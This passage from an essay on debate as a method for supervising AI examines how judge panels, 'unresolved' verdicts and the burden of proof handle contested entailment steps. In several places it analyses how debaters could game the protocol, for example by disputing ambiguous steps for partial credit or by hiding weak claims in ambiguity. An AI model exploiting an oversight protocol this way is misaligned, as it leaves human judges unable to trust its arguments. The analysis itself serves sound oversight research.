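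A panel is more useful for detecting disagreement than for settling it. Suppose ten people judge a step, and the developer accepts it if at least eight approve, rejects it if at most two do, and otherwise marks it "unresolved". A step that 95% of readers accept will be marked unresolved 1% of the time, compared with 87% for a step that 55% accept.

A single judge could also report uncertainty. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges gave probabilities, so they could show low confidence when a debate didn't help them decide. This works if judges recognise the hard cases. When Riedler and colleagues' annotators disagreed, those on both sides were often confident, so disagreement within a panel would probably be a more reliable sign of contested entailment than one person's stated confidence.

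Allowing "unresolved" changes debaters' incentives. If it counts as half a win, a critic facing a sound argument can expect about 0.46 points by disputing a contested step and almost nothing by disputing a clear one. Irving and colleagues foresaw this danger and want judges to reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if the debater can show that the ignorance is justified. Otherwise, debaters may learn to argue that nothing can ever be known. For entailment, this could mean requiring a debater to produce two reasonable readings of the text that lead to different verdicts.

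It also matters whether an unresolved step counts against the critic or the author. If it counts against the critic, an author can protect a weak claim by making it ambiguous, but if it counts against the author, many sound arguments will fail. When a fifth of the steps are contested, a critic who looks for them could defeat about 80% of sound ten-step arguments under the ten-person rule. This falls to about 17% if the author can reduce contested steps to 2%.

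Putting the burden on the author therefore seems the better default, because authors can often reword a claim so that almost everyone accepts it, as in the Paddy Power example. This default will still exclude some useful conclusions.

Irving and Askell expect some disagreements to persist even if people had unlimited time to reflect. They consider inaction a safe fallback in most cases, although not for a driver whose brakes have failed. Leaving a contested claim out of a summary is usually harmless too, but it may not be if the claim is a warning about a drug.

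### Passing steps upward or spelling them out

A developer can send a contested step to someone more qualified instead of leaving it unresolved. This works when the disagreement comes from missing knowledge, as with the phonetic symbol for the Spanish ñ, but an expert has no special authority on whether "no offense was meant" is an apology. Referrals could also become expensive, since the ten-person rule would leave about 63% of debates unresolved if 71% of disputed steps are contested.

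Checking whether the contested step affects the conclusion would often take less work. In the caffeine review, the model could run the analysis with and without the disputed study. If caffeine appears to help either way, nobody has to decide whether the study is flawed. If the result changes, the report should give both versions and explain the choice between them.

Another response is to ask for more explicit steps. This helps when the author has left out a fact that can be checked, such as whether the photographer called Richardson is Terry Richardson, which a second document might confirm. In other cases, the extra step only moves the disagreement to a new premise. If the author adds the premise that saying "no offense was meant" is a way of apologising, the conclusion follows easily, but readers who rejected the original claim will reject the premise.

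More steps also give judges more chances to disagree. If judges agree on a step 90% of the time and the author splits it in two, they must agree on each half at least 95% of the time to agree on both halves more often than they agreed on the original step. Mathematics can avoid this limit because software can check the smallest steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and keep prover-estimator debate for less exact ones. Most questions about what a text supports would fall in the second group.

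For a step like Sir James's nod, the author can state how strong the inference is. "Sir James probably agrees" needs less evidence than "Sir James agrees", and some of the people who chose neutral might accept it. Irving and colleagues similarly suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They caution that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that only experiments will show whether such debates work.
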